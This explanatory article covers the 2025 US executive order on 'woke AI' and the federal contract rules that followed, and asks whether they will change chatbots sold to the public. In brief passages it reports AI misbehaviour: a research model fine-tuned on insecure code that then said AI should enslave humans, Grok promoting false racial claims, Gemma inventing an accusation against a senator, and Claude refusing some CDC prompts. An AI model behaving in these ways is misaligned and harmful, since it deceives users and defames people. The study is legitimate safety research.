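# Will US federal "unbiased AI" procurement rules reshape AI models sold to the public?

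## What the federal rules require of AI vendors

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It bars US federal agencies from buying large language models (LLMs) unless the models meet two requirements, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, which Trump named the Unbiased AI Principles. LLMs are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they learn from enormous quantities of text how to answer what a user types. Over the next fifteen months, the White House budget office and several agencies turned the two principles into contract terms.

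As written, the terms bind only companies that sell to the government, and only in what they sell to it. Critics argue that because companies build one model for everybody, requirements written for federal buyers will also shape the chatbots the public uses. Defenders reply that the government, like any customer, may choose what to buy. The effect on public models depends largely on what the terms require and which part of a model a vendor would have to change to meet them.

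### How a model gets its political manner

A developer first trains a model to predict what comes next in a large body of text, much of it from the internet. The opinions in that text, and how often each appears, influence the model's answers even if nobody intended it. In post-training, people, or other models following written guidelines, rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones that score well. The developer can use this stage to teach a chatbot to stay out of the abortion debate, for example, or to decline certain requests. Both kinds of training change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so they affect every customer who uses those weights.

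A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, for example to present several views on contested questions. Whoever runs the model can rewrite the prompt in minutes, even for a single customer, without retraining the model.

The order's leading example is a failure of this kind of tuning. In February 2024 users found that Google's Gemini drew popes, America's founders and even German soldiers of the Second World War as women or people of colour. Google had tuned its image generator to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. It suspended Gemini's images of people within days, but by then many conservatives had taken the pictures as proof that AI companies were building their politics into their products. Seventeen months later Trump cited the episode in the order, which the White House published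 as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He did not name Gemini, but complained that "one major AI model" had changed the race or sex of "the Pope, the Founding Fathers, and Vikings" because its makers had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy.

### The order

The truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The neutrality principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Trump defined DEI broadly, so that in AI it includes distorting facts about race or sex, and also merely using concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic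 racism.

The neutrality principle also says developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". That exception considerably weakens the ban. Trump instructed the budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A company that openly discloses a judgment it has built in can therefore argue that it complies, though the principle also includes the sentence about neutral tools, and the order does not specify which prevails. A slant that a model picked up unintentionally from its training text seems to fall outside the ban on intentional encoding.

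Each new LLM contract must require compliance with the principles. If a vendor breaches the contract and does not fix the breach within a reasonable period, the agency may terminate the contract and charge the vendor the costs of taking the system out of service. Trump disclaimed any wider aim, writing that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

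### The OMB memo

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issued its instructions on December 11, 2025, as Memorandum M-26-04. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned a demand for neutral models largely into a demand for paperwork. Agencies must request four things from every LLM vendor:

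- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product;
- a model, system or data card, a summary document that typically covers training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

Most of this already exists for any well-known commercial model. An agency may also request more detailed information, including training decisions that affect factual accuracy, system prompts (especially those for questions where reliable information is missing or open to interpretation), and the kinds of output that the vendor's safety filters block. It can ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests; Vought's example is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. It can also ask what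 the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one, including state and foreign governments. Vought left each agency to decide what to request, and suggested that public-facing models may need more documentation than others.

He also told agencies to label the relevant contract requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". The stated purpose is to support termination when a vendor refuses to correct a violation, but "material" is also a term in fraud law, as discussed below. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they exercise an option to extend.

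National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the memo to them where they can. Agencies need not apply it to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, or to AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. For image generators, which prompted the complaint about popes and Vikings, the memo serves as guidance "where practicable". The memo expires after two years, on December 11, 2027, unless the OMB director decides otherwise.

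Vought's restatement of the neutrality principle matches the order word for word, except that it omits "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas". The omission did not change the law, because the order still contains those words, but it gave agencies a version they could copy into their contracts without naming DEI.

### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the main federal purchasing agency, and other agencies order through the contracts it negotiates, so its contract terms reach many vendors at once. GSA published its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026. The draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed both principles, and it named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to avoid. It was stricter than the order on one point, because it forbade contractors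 to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments but left out the exception for judgments that the user prompted or could readily see.

GSA also reserved the right to test systems at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. The tests were to examine the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which suggests they would cover the government's version of a product rather than the public's. GSA set no cap on decommissioning costs. Another provision barred systems from refusing government requests based on the vendor's own policies, but GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights.

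Lawyers immediately objected that the draft was vague. The law firm Baker Botts warned in *GSA’s New AI Clause* that it gave no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure, so a company's routine tests for demographic bias might count as ideology.

GSA published a second draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on June 17, 2026, and took comments until August 3. GSA gave way on much else, including the ban on refusals, but made the text on neutrality stricter. The lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) pointed out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the draft removed the words "commercial efforts" and required contractors to "ensure" compliance. The draft also replaced the reference to DEI with a list of ways ideology might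 enter a model: the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), the reference documents a model consults, and system prompts. The list covered every stage of building a model, from the weights that all customers share to the instructions written for one customer.

The June draft did improve a vendor's position once a dispute had begun. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that a contractor would owe decommissioning costs only after receiving written notice and failing to fix the problem, that the government would have to explain the basis for its finding, and that the costs would be capped.

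This did not satisfy the vendors. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Salesforce, called the neutrality terms infeasible. It argued that nobody can guarantee accurate answers from language models, because they work by probability, and that engineers cannot turn "neutral" and "nonpartisan" into technical measures. It also said the draft contradicted itself by telling contractors to detect and reduce bias while implying that they must not filter what a model says. It objected to undisclosed benchmarks because a company cannot build to a specification it has never seen. The alliance asked GSA to require "commercially reasonable efforts", make the benchmarks public, and remove liability for decommissioning costs. ACT (2026), another trade group, wanted protection for ordinary good-faith choices of training data.

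Other companies were more worried about being held responsible for models they did not build. Palantir, whose platforms run other firms' models, thought it irrational to hold a platform provider to standards for systems outside its control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Microsoft and Nvidia raised similar concerns about third-party and open models, according to K. Sophie Will's FedScoop article *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Will also quotes a comment from a coalition of government contractors, which said that companies in these roles "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Civil liberties groups, including EPIC (2026), also asked GSA to strike the principles, but for different reasons.

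Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, disputed the vendors' complaints. He told NOTUS that he did not believe the companies were confused: "I think they totally understand what the contract means" (*Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump's Proposed 'Woke' AI Ban*). But he acknowledged that how to enforce neutrality needed more work.

GSA released the final text at the end of September 2026, and it became mandatory for covered new contracts on October 19. GSA had removed most of the neutrality language. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the text no longer included the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" or nearly any use of the term "unbiased AI principles". A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" so that it answers factual questions with accuracy,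 scientific inquiry and objectivity, and must have it acknowledge uncertainty. This is close to the truth-seeking principle alone, and about as strong as the software alliance had requested. The requirement still applies to the shared weights because it covers training, but a company that already tries to make its product accurate would have little to change.

The government gave up less on testing. It "reserves the right" to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase carried over from the March draft. It may also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. A contractor has seven days to report a change that makes a model's output materially more biased or less truthful. Vendors can still owe decommissioning costs, but these are capped at 25% of the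 task or delivery order affected, so a vendor that lost a $2 million order would owe at most $500,000. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods tied to the principles on request, although GSA deleted the passage that defined them.

The clause covers purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, including purchases of chatbots, agents and document tools with built-in AI. It does not apply when the contractor uses a model only on its own internal systems, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

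### Stricter terms at other agencies

Despite GSA's retreat, the order still requires every agency head to put both principles into LLM contracts. Some agencies have written their own terms, which can be much tougher. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, contains the most demanding clause of those described here. Under that clause, a model's default answers may not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user asks for a particular perspective. The vendor must test for systematic bias and recheck compliance every year. If the department finds a material bias, the vendor must correct it at no charge, which may include "model or configuration adjustments". Compliance is a condition of payment. The department has so far left out its management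 and operating contracts, under which contractors run its national laboratories, because it had not worked out how to apply the policy to research.

The Pentagon issued its guidance on October 20, 2026, three weeks after GSA had cut most of the same language. John Tenaglia, its head of contracting policy, told acquisition leaders that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and sent them three templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The office that needs the AI uses one to select how much transparency to require. Another tells bidders which documents to submit, and the third supplies contract wording. All three keep the Unbiased AI Principles, but military components may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, so the templates do not set a single standard. The department's January 2026 AI strategy had already made a related test, "model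 objectivity", a primary buying criterion without defining it, a choice that the legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* criticises.

A company that sells the same model to several federal agencies may therefore promise reasonable efforts at accuracy under a GSA contract, neutral default answers to the Energy Department, and something between the two to the Navy.

### How procurement lawyers read the duties

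Lawyers who advise contractors have mostly treated the rules as disclosure requirements that carry serious legal risks. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) stressed that the OMB memo doesn't prohibit any particular model and calls only for information about how vendors build, train and modify their models. The firm still called it the federal government's most significant regulation of AI to that date, because the government is the world's largest buyer and its terms can affect how companies develop products. Among the risks it listed for a vendor that fails a material requirement were termination, protests by losing bidders, exclusion from federal contracting and liability under the False Claims Act.

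Vendors worry most about the last of these. Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, and a whistleblower can bring the case and keep a share of the proceeds. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The falsehood must also be material to the government's decision to pay, which is why OMB's instruction on that word matters. The government cannot rely on the label alone, because the Supreme Court held in 2016, in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, that calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant to materiality but not enough to prove it.

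So a false assurance of neutrality could bring liability in principle, but it may be hard to prove. A court would need some way to establish that the model was not neutral and that the vendor knew this or recklessly ignored it. Jessica Tillipman, who heads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, told NOTUS while the June draft was pending that the act was "a huge penalty for something that I think is such a mushy framework". She asked whether truth in such a contract might come to mean whatever the party in power believes.

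The final GSA clause lowers the risk considerably, because a vendor that promises reasonable efforts makes a false statement only if it doesn't make those efforts. The Energy Department's version leaves vendors more exposed, because they promise to deliver neutral default answers and payment depends on it. Under any of these texts, it would be easier to prove a case against a vendor that hid a system prompt the agency had asked for or altered its bias test results, because the deception could be checked against documents.

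As of early December 2026, no agency had announced a contract termination, a decommissioning charge or a False Claims Act suit over the principles. The administration's best-known break with an AI company was over a different issue. In February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and called the company "woke", after it had asked the Pentagon not to use its systems for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

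The text may also change again. GSA issued its clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes it permanent. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment but has set no dates. In the meantime, it planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing catalogue of contracts that agencies order from, in an update scheduled for November 6.

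## The case that federal terms will change consumer models

Critics of the order doubt that companies can confine its effects to their government customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued soon after Trump signed the order that lucrative contracts push companies to build in features or biases they would otherwise leave out, and that these "often roll down to the user". According to the Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), a student who asks ChatGPT about climate change would probably get much the same answers as an Environmental Protection Agency employee using it to assess grant applications.

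### One model for every customer

The order allows agencies to buy only models *developed* in accordance with the Unbiased AI Principles. In joint comments to GSA, the advocacy groups CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) described this requirement as an attempt to influence AI companies' development decisions. A company does most of its development on one set of weights, which it sells to everybody. If those weights don't comply, it can build a separate model for the government, change the shared model, or give up federal sales. Critics expect many companies to change the shared model because that costs least.

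Whether a company changes its consumer model to meet federal terms depends on the profit and costs involved. In an example with invented figures, a company makes $60 million a year in profit from federal agencies. A separate government model would cost $40 million a year, since the company would have to train and test it again with every release. Changing the shared model would cost $10 million in engineering, plus the profit lost from consumers who dislike the result. If that loss is $5 million, the change costs $15 million, which is less than the cost of a separate model or the profit lost by giving up federal sales. The table varies one assumption at a time.

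| Invented case | Separate version | Change the shared model | Give up federal sales | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few consumers mind the change | $40m | $15m | $60m | Change the shared model |
| Many mind, and the company loses $50m | $40m | $60m | $60m | Separate version |
| Federal profit is only $10m | $40m | $15m | $10m | Give up federal sales |
| A system prompt satisfies the agency | $1m | $15m | $60m | Separate version |

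So the argument works when federal business is valuable, consumers hardly notice the changes, and only retraining will satisfy the government. The last condition is the weakest. The Brennan Center lists several ways a company might comply: filters that block whole subjects, instructions to deny the effects of climate change, a rule that treats chosen documents as authoritative, or training on slanted data. Of these, only the training has to affect the model sold to the public. A company can apply the others to the government's version alone, though it may not bother to keep the two versions separate.

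Agencies do sometimes use the ordinary commercial product. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency. This supports the critics' premise that public and government users may share a model, but it also shows a vendor adapting its product for one agency.

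Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) predicted that Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI could absorb the cost and legal risk of compliance, while start-ups might struggle. Start-ups would also be least able to afford a second model for federal customers.

Most of these warnings predate GSA's final clause, which requires only reasonable efforts at accuracy. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had fought the drafts, told FedScoop that the reduced version would have "significantly fewer harmful effects". He still thought an official could use it to try to coerce a vendor. The one-model argument now depends on stricter terms, such as the Energy Department's, or on what officials do outside the contract.

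### What federal business is worth

The best-known federal AI deals are small compared with the companies that signed them. In July 2025 the Pentagon reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it could bring in an average of at most about $100 million a year. That is about 0.7% of the company's annual revenue rate in February 2026, which it put at about $14 billion.

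Civilian agencies paid almost nothing. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) puts the price of xAI's 18-month deal at 42 cents per agency and OpenAI's deal at $1. xAI would have collected $168 if 400 agencies had taken up its offer, and no company would retrain its main product to protect that income.

Companies presumably accept such prices to win later business. The Brennan Center called the Pentagon agreements an "on-ramp" to larger multiyear contracts and thought the administration could use that prospect as leverage. *Trump’s ‘anti-woke AI’ order could reshape how US tech companies train* reports experts' fears that, because developers are spending cash quickly and want federal money, they would align their models with White House rhetoric. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the prospect of federal contracts influences them.

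The government can also cost a company far more than the value of a lost contract. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because the Pentagon named it a security risk in March 2026. That is many times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. In the third invented case above, the company gives up federal sales because that costs it only $10 million, while changing the shared model would cost $15 million. If leaving on bad terms also cost it $500 million in private business, changing the model would be much cheaper than leaving.

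### The break with Anthropic

Some critics therefore worry less about the contract terms than about informal pressure from officials through threats, investigations and public attacks. The Brennan Center asked what would happen if a chatbot's answer offended the administration and went viral. It noted that Trump had threatened to cancel SpaceX's federal contracts after falling out with Elon Musk, though he later backed off. In 2019, Amazon sued, alleging that Trump had used improper pressure to steer a $10 billion military cloud contract to Microsoft. The Pentagon eventually replaced that contract and gave Amazon a share of the new one.

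Anthropic's dispute with the administration is the most serious case so far, and it began with accusations about politics. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it and hurt start-ups, and of trying to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states such as California. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported much of the administration's AI policy and that the California safety law it backed spared smaller developers. He said the claim that its models were unusually biased was unfounded.

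The Pentagon, by contrast, objected to Anthropic's restrictions on military use. In autumn 2025 it told the company to drop them and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

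Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Agencies from the Treasury to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped using Claude within days. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

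Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in two courts on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, which the government appealed, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief in the parallel case. On August 27 she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, and had wanted to make a public example of it. Her evidence included an email that a senior Pentagon official sent Anthropic the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

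But the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one, after refusing in April to suspend it. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing military tasks. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and defense work.

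On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

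The 2026 break concerned limits on military use, not political slant. The limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, and they applied largely to a government version of Claude, so the dispute can't show that the Unbiased AI Principles change what the public gets. It does show that the administration will apply the word "woke" to a disagreement about weapons, and will try to punish a vendor well beyond refusing to buy from it. Employees of OpenAI and Google and several technology trade groups filed briefs on Anthropic's side, so others in the industry evidently thought the dispute could affect them too. But a company that yielded on political answers would be choosing differently from Anthropic, which kept both limits at what it says was enormous cost.

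### Attorneys general and Congress

Other officials have challenged consumer chatbots directly. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a prompt to have chatbots rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Brookings reports that he alleged bias because the chatbots had put Trump last, and accused them of disregarding "objective historical facts". Such a ranking is mostly a matter of opinion and therefore a poor test of factual accuracy. Bailey was complaining about the public product, so a separate government model would not have satisfied him.

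In March 2025, Representative Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for records of any contact with the Biden administration about restricting AI models' output. That autumn Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google that its open model Gemma had generated a false allegation of sexual misconduct against her, and she called this part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, though developers could still reach it by other means. No procurement rule was involved. But a company has good reason to act on a false accusation against a named person of any party, so the case is weak evidence of how Google would treat a complaint about slant.

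Democrats have pushed the other way. *Trump's order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says* reports that Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts urged AI companies to resist the order, which he considers unconstitutional. He didn't accept that models were "woke". Because Markey had no contracts to withhold and his party was in the minority, he could do little more than ask companies to resist.

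### What the terms could do to work on discrimination

Civil rights groups object to the content of the order as well as its reach. Developers work hard to reduce the stereotypes that models pick up in training, and EFF argues that the terms would make them undo that work. It cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, which gave darker skin to 80% of the prison inmates it drew, although people of colour are less than half of US prisoners. More than 90% of the judges in AI-generated images were men, although women are 34% of real judges. The Brennan Center worried that a model that associates the word "Muslim" with anger might make a military analyst more likely to mistake civilians for threats.

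Some researchers think the complaint about "woke" models is mostly mistaken. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in an NPR story published by Michigan Public (2025) that most of the examples she had seen conservatives cite were models refusing to confirm conspiracy theories or racist claims. If she is right, vendors trying to satisfy the government might weaken ordinary protections against slurs and harassment.

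The administration responds that it is asking for accuracy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) promises Americans "reliable, objective information". Besides the historical images discussed above, the order cites a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, and another that told a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Sacks told reporters that among ideological biases "really DEI is the main one".

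The two sides disagree less about some of these examples than their language suggests. A model that draws far too many dark-skinned inmates is inaccurate, and a truth-seeking rule gives developers a reason to correct it. But Google's images of Black and Asian German soldiers came from an attempt to correct skewed images, so a cautious vendor may decide it is safest to correct nothing. The order's broad definition of DEI makes that more likely, because a developer may need a concept such as unconscious bias to describe what it is fixing.

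Federal policy could also reach commercial models through the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to managing AI risks. In his AI Action Plan, released with the order, Trump told the institute to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the guide. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) explains that the guide is voluntary and serves the private sector as well as agencies. Companies that follow it would have less official backing for tests of discriminatory output, whether or not they sell to the government.

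### Should a government specify a model's values?

People who work on AI safety have reason to worry that training a model to satisfy an official on one subject might change its behavior on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans, and it gave answers of this kind to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time. The experiment used insecure code rather than political opinions, so it is unclear how far the result applies to neutrality training.

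Others think that a government should specify some of a model's values. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that developers should build AI agents that refuse to break important laws, especially when the agents work for the state. It warns that an official with obedient AI agents would no longer need human staff, who might refuse an illegal order. The case for government involvement is stronger here than for the neutrality principle, because statutes and courts settle what the law requires, while neutrality has no comparable standard.

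Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy campaigns for safeguards on government AI, is the most sympathetic of these critics to the principles. She calls them "great principles to aim for" but complains that the administration barely enforces them. The OMB memo lets vendors test themselves and largely does not apply to existing contracts. Her organisation and others warned OMB that xAI's Grok had promoted a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll, yet the government kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok wants independent tests and public records of what agencies buy. Selective enforcement would also strengthen the critics' case about pressure, because vendors would learn to avoid the errors that annoy the administration rather than errors in general.

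### The comparison with China

Several critics liken the order to Chinese censorship. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, a July 2025 Associated Press story (WCCB Charlotte), said the order "mimics China's state-driven approach" to making AI fit the ruling party's values. Brookings made the same comparison.

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve ideals that includes patriotism and harmony. They also bar models from producing content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms national unity, among other things. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Trump's order, by contrast, covers models that federal agencies buy and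 doesn't regulate those sold to the public.

In China, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of sampled questions on forbidden topics, but no more than 5% of sampled questions it should answer. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

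American vendors face much looser controls than Chinese providers. OMB asks mainly for documents, no agency has to approve a chatbot before the public can use it, and the usual penalty is a lost contract and some costs. The incentives are more similar. "Ideological dogma" is about as vague as "core socialist values", and a company that can't tell what is prohibited may avoid more than it has to. But an American company that doesn't comply can still sell the same chatbot to everyone except the government, which a Chinese provider can't do at home.

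## The case that the rules reach only federal purchases

Defenders of the order argue that Trump has set a specification for what the government buys, as any large customer might. An army that orders green trucks, for example, does not regulate the colour of family cars. American vendors can still sell whatever they like to everyone except the government.

The text mostly supports this reading. Agencies must write terms covering "the procured LLM", and according to the White House text, the government should be "hesitant to regulate" private models but has an "obligation not to procure" models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025) is a discussion of the text from nine days after the signing. In it, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, recalled fears that the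 government would judge a company by all its models, including those for the public. Under the actual order, he said, a company may sell the public a "WokeGPT" so long as the government gets something else. The Meltzer Center, a diversity research centre at New York University's law school, agrees that the order does not directly restrict private sales, but adds that federal purchasing standards have influenced wider markets.

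### What officials said about scope

David Sacks, who designed the order with Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, described it as a purchasing rule. Axios reports that Sacks told journalists on the day of the signing that GSA would write contract language requiring the models the government bought to meet "a standard of truthfulness". He also wrote on X that "the federal government will not be buying WokeAI", as quoted in a story carried by WCCB Charlotte.

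Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, discussed the order in an interview on his last day at the White House in August 2025 (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball 2025, *Navigating AI Policy*). Rozenshtein suggested that the order had two authors, one who attacked DEI in the preamble and another who wrote sober instructions to agencies. Ball partly agreed, but called the internal discussions "nuanced and focused". He also thought the problem was real, and said that developers had embedded "DEI or woke principles" in their models.

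The White House science office took a similar position on private models in 2026, when it defended a separate order about models with advanced hacking abilities. *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, from the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, quotes the office as saying that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

Trump went further at the signing, encouraging "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". The remark carried no penalty and has no legal force, but it strongly suggests he wanted changes beyond what agencies buy.

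Michael Kratsios, who directs the science office, came closest to saying how that might happen. At a Senate hearing on September 10, 2025, Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, read out answers his staff had just got from ChatGPT. It had answered yes when asked whether children should receive gender-affirming care, and no when asked whether God is real. Kratsios replied that the executive branch's power lay in procurement. He called the order a tool to "move the companies in a direction towards" accurate models, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. He said most developers were eager to sell to the government, so "we have a lot of leverage here", and added that the order, along with support for open-source models, could help give the American people accurate models.

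When a senator complained about ChatGPT's answers, the president's science adviser offered a purchasing rule as the remedy. His response is hard to reconcile with the claim that the administration cares only about its own software, though it isn't evidence that the rule will change ChatGPT's answers.

Officials also expected vendors to act before any contract required it. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, said that the makers of leading models "know that these are our expectations going forward", according to IT Brew's *Woke AI not yet part of private–public partnerships* (2025). OMB had not yet issued its instructions at the time, and the companies told IT Brew that they had not yet made their government models "anti-woke".

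### Supporters and sceptics on the right

Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist whom Sacks asked for help in defining "woke AI", thinks a narrow rule can have a wide effect. In City Journal the week of the signing, he wrote that companies remain "free to select any operating ideology". But he also argued that the government is often the largest customer of big technology firms, and that its requirements will therefore "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence". Rufo welcomes this wider influence, which the EFF fears. His premise that the government is often the largest customer looks weak for AI companies, though, because the known federal deals bring in little compared with their other revenue.

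Rufo also described the order more broadly than its text allows, writing that Washington will not do business with *companies* whose models promote the listed ideas. The contract terms apply to the model an agency buys. If officials applied Rufo's version, selling the government a separate edition would not protect a vendor, because they could still refuse to do business with the vendor over its consumer chatbot.

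R Street, a free-market think tank that generally opposes technology regulation, judged that the order was "unlikely to alter the trajectory of the LLM market" or to conflict with the First Amendment, because it does not directly regulate how anyone builds or uses a model. It worried more about state laws such as Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which apply to private developers whether or not they sell to the state. It wanted Congress to override those laws.

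But R Street also thought that letting the government define ideological bias, even for its own contracts, "could set a dangerous precedent". Its analysts noted that nobody had formally defined terms such as "top-down" and "bias", which leaves this administration and later ones free to interpret them. They quoted Greg Lukianoff, head of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, as saying that things "always get hairy" once officials decide what such principles mean in practice.

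If vendors can satisfy one president by adjusting a federal product, they can do the same for the next, and the public's chatbots need not change with each election. Unlike the OMB memo, the order has no end date, so the next president will inherit it unless Trump revokes it. A Democratic president could keep its truth-seeking principle word for word and find that a model fails it by playing down climate change. That finding would affect the public's chatbots only if vendors changed them along with the federal product.

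### Selling a government version

The main economic reply to the one-model argument is that vendors already sell products made for public agencies. Four of the best known launched in 2025, and the descriptions below come from their launch announcements.

| Product | Hosting and security | Post-training | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | The agency's own Microsoft cloud | No separate training announced | GPT-4o, then also in the public ChatGPT |
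| Claude Gov | Classified networks | Adapted to refuse less over classified material and to understand intelligence documents better | Custom Claude models for national security agencies |
| Gemini for Government | Google services cleared for sensitive federal data | No separate training announced | Google's commercial Gemini models |
| Grok for Government | Government access, with classified hosting planned | Custom versions offered to some national security customers | Commercial Grok models |

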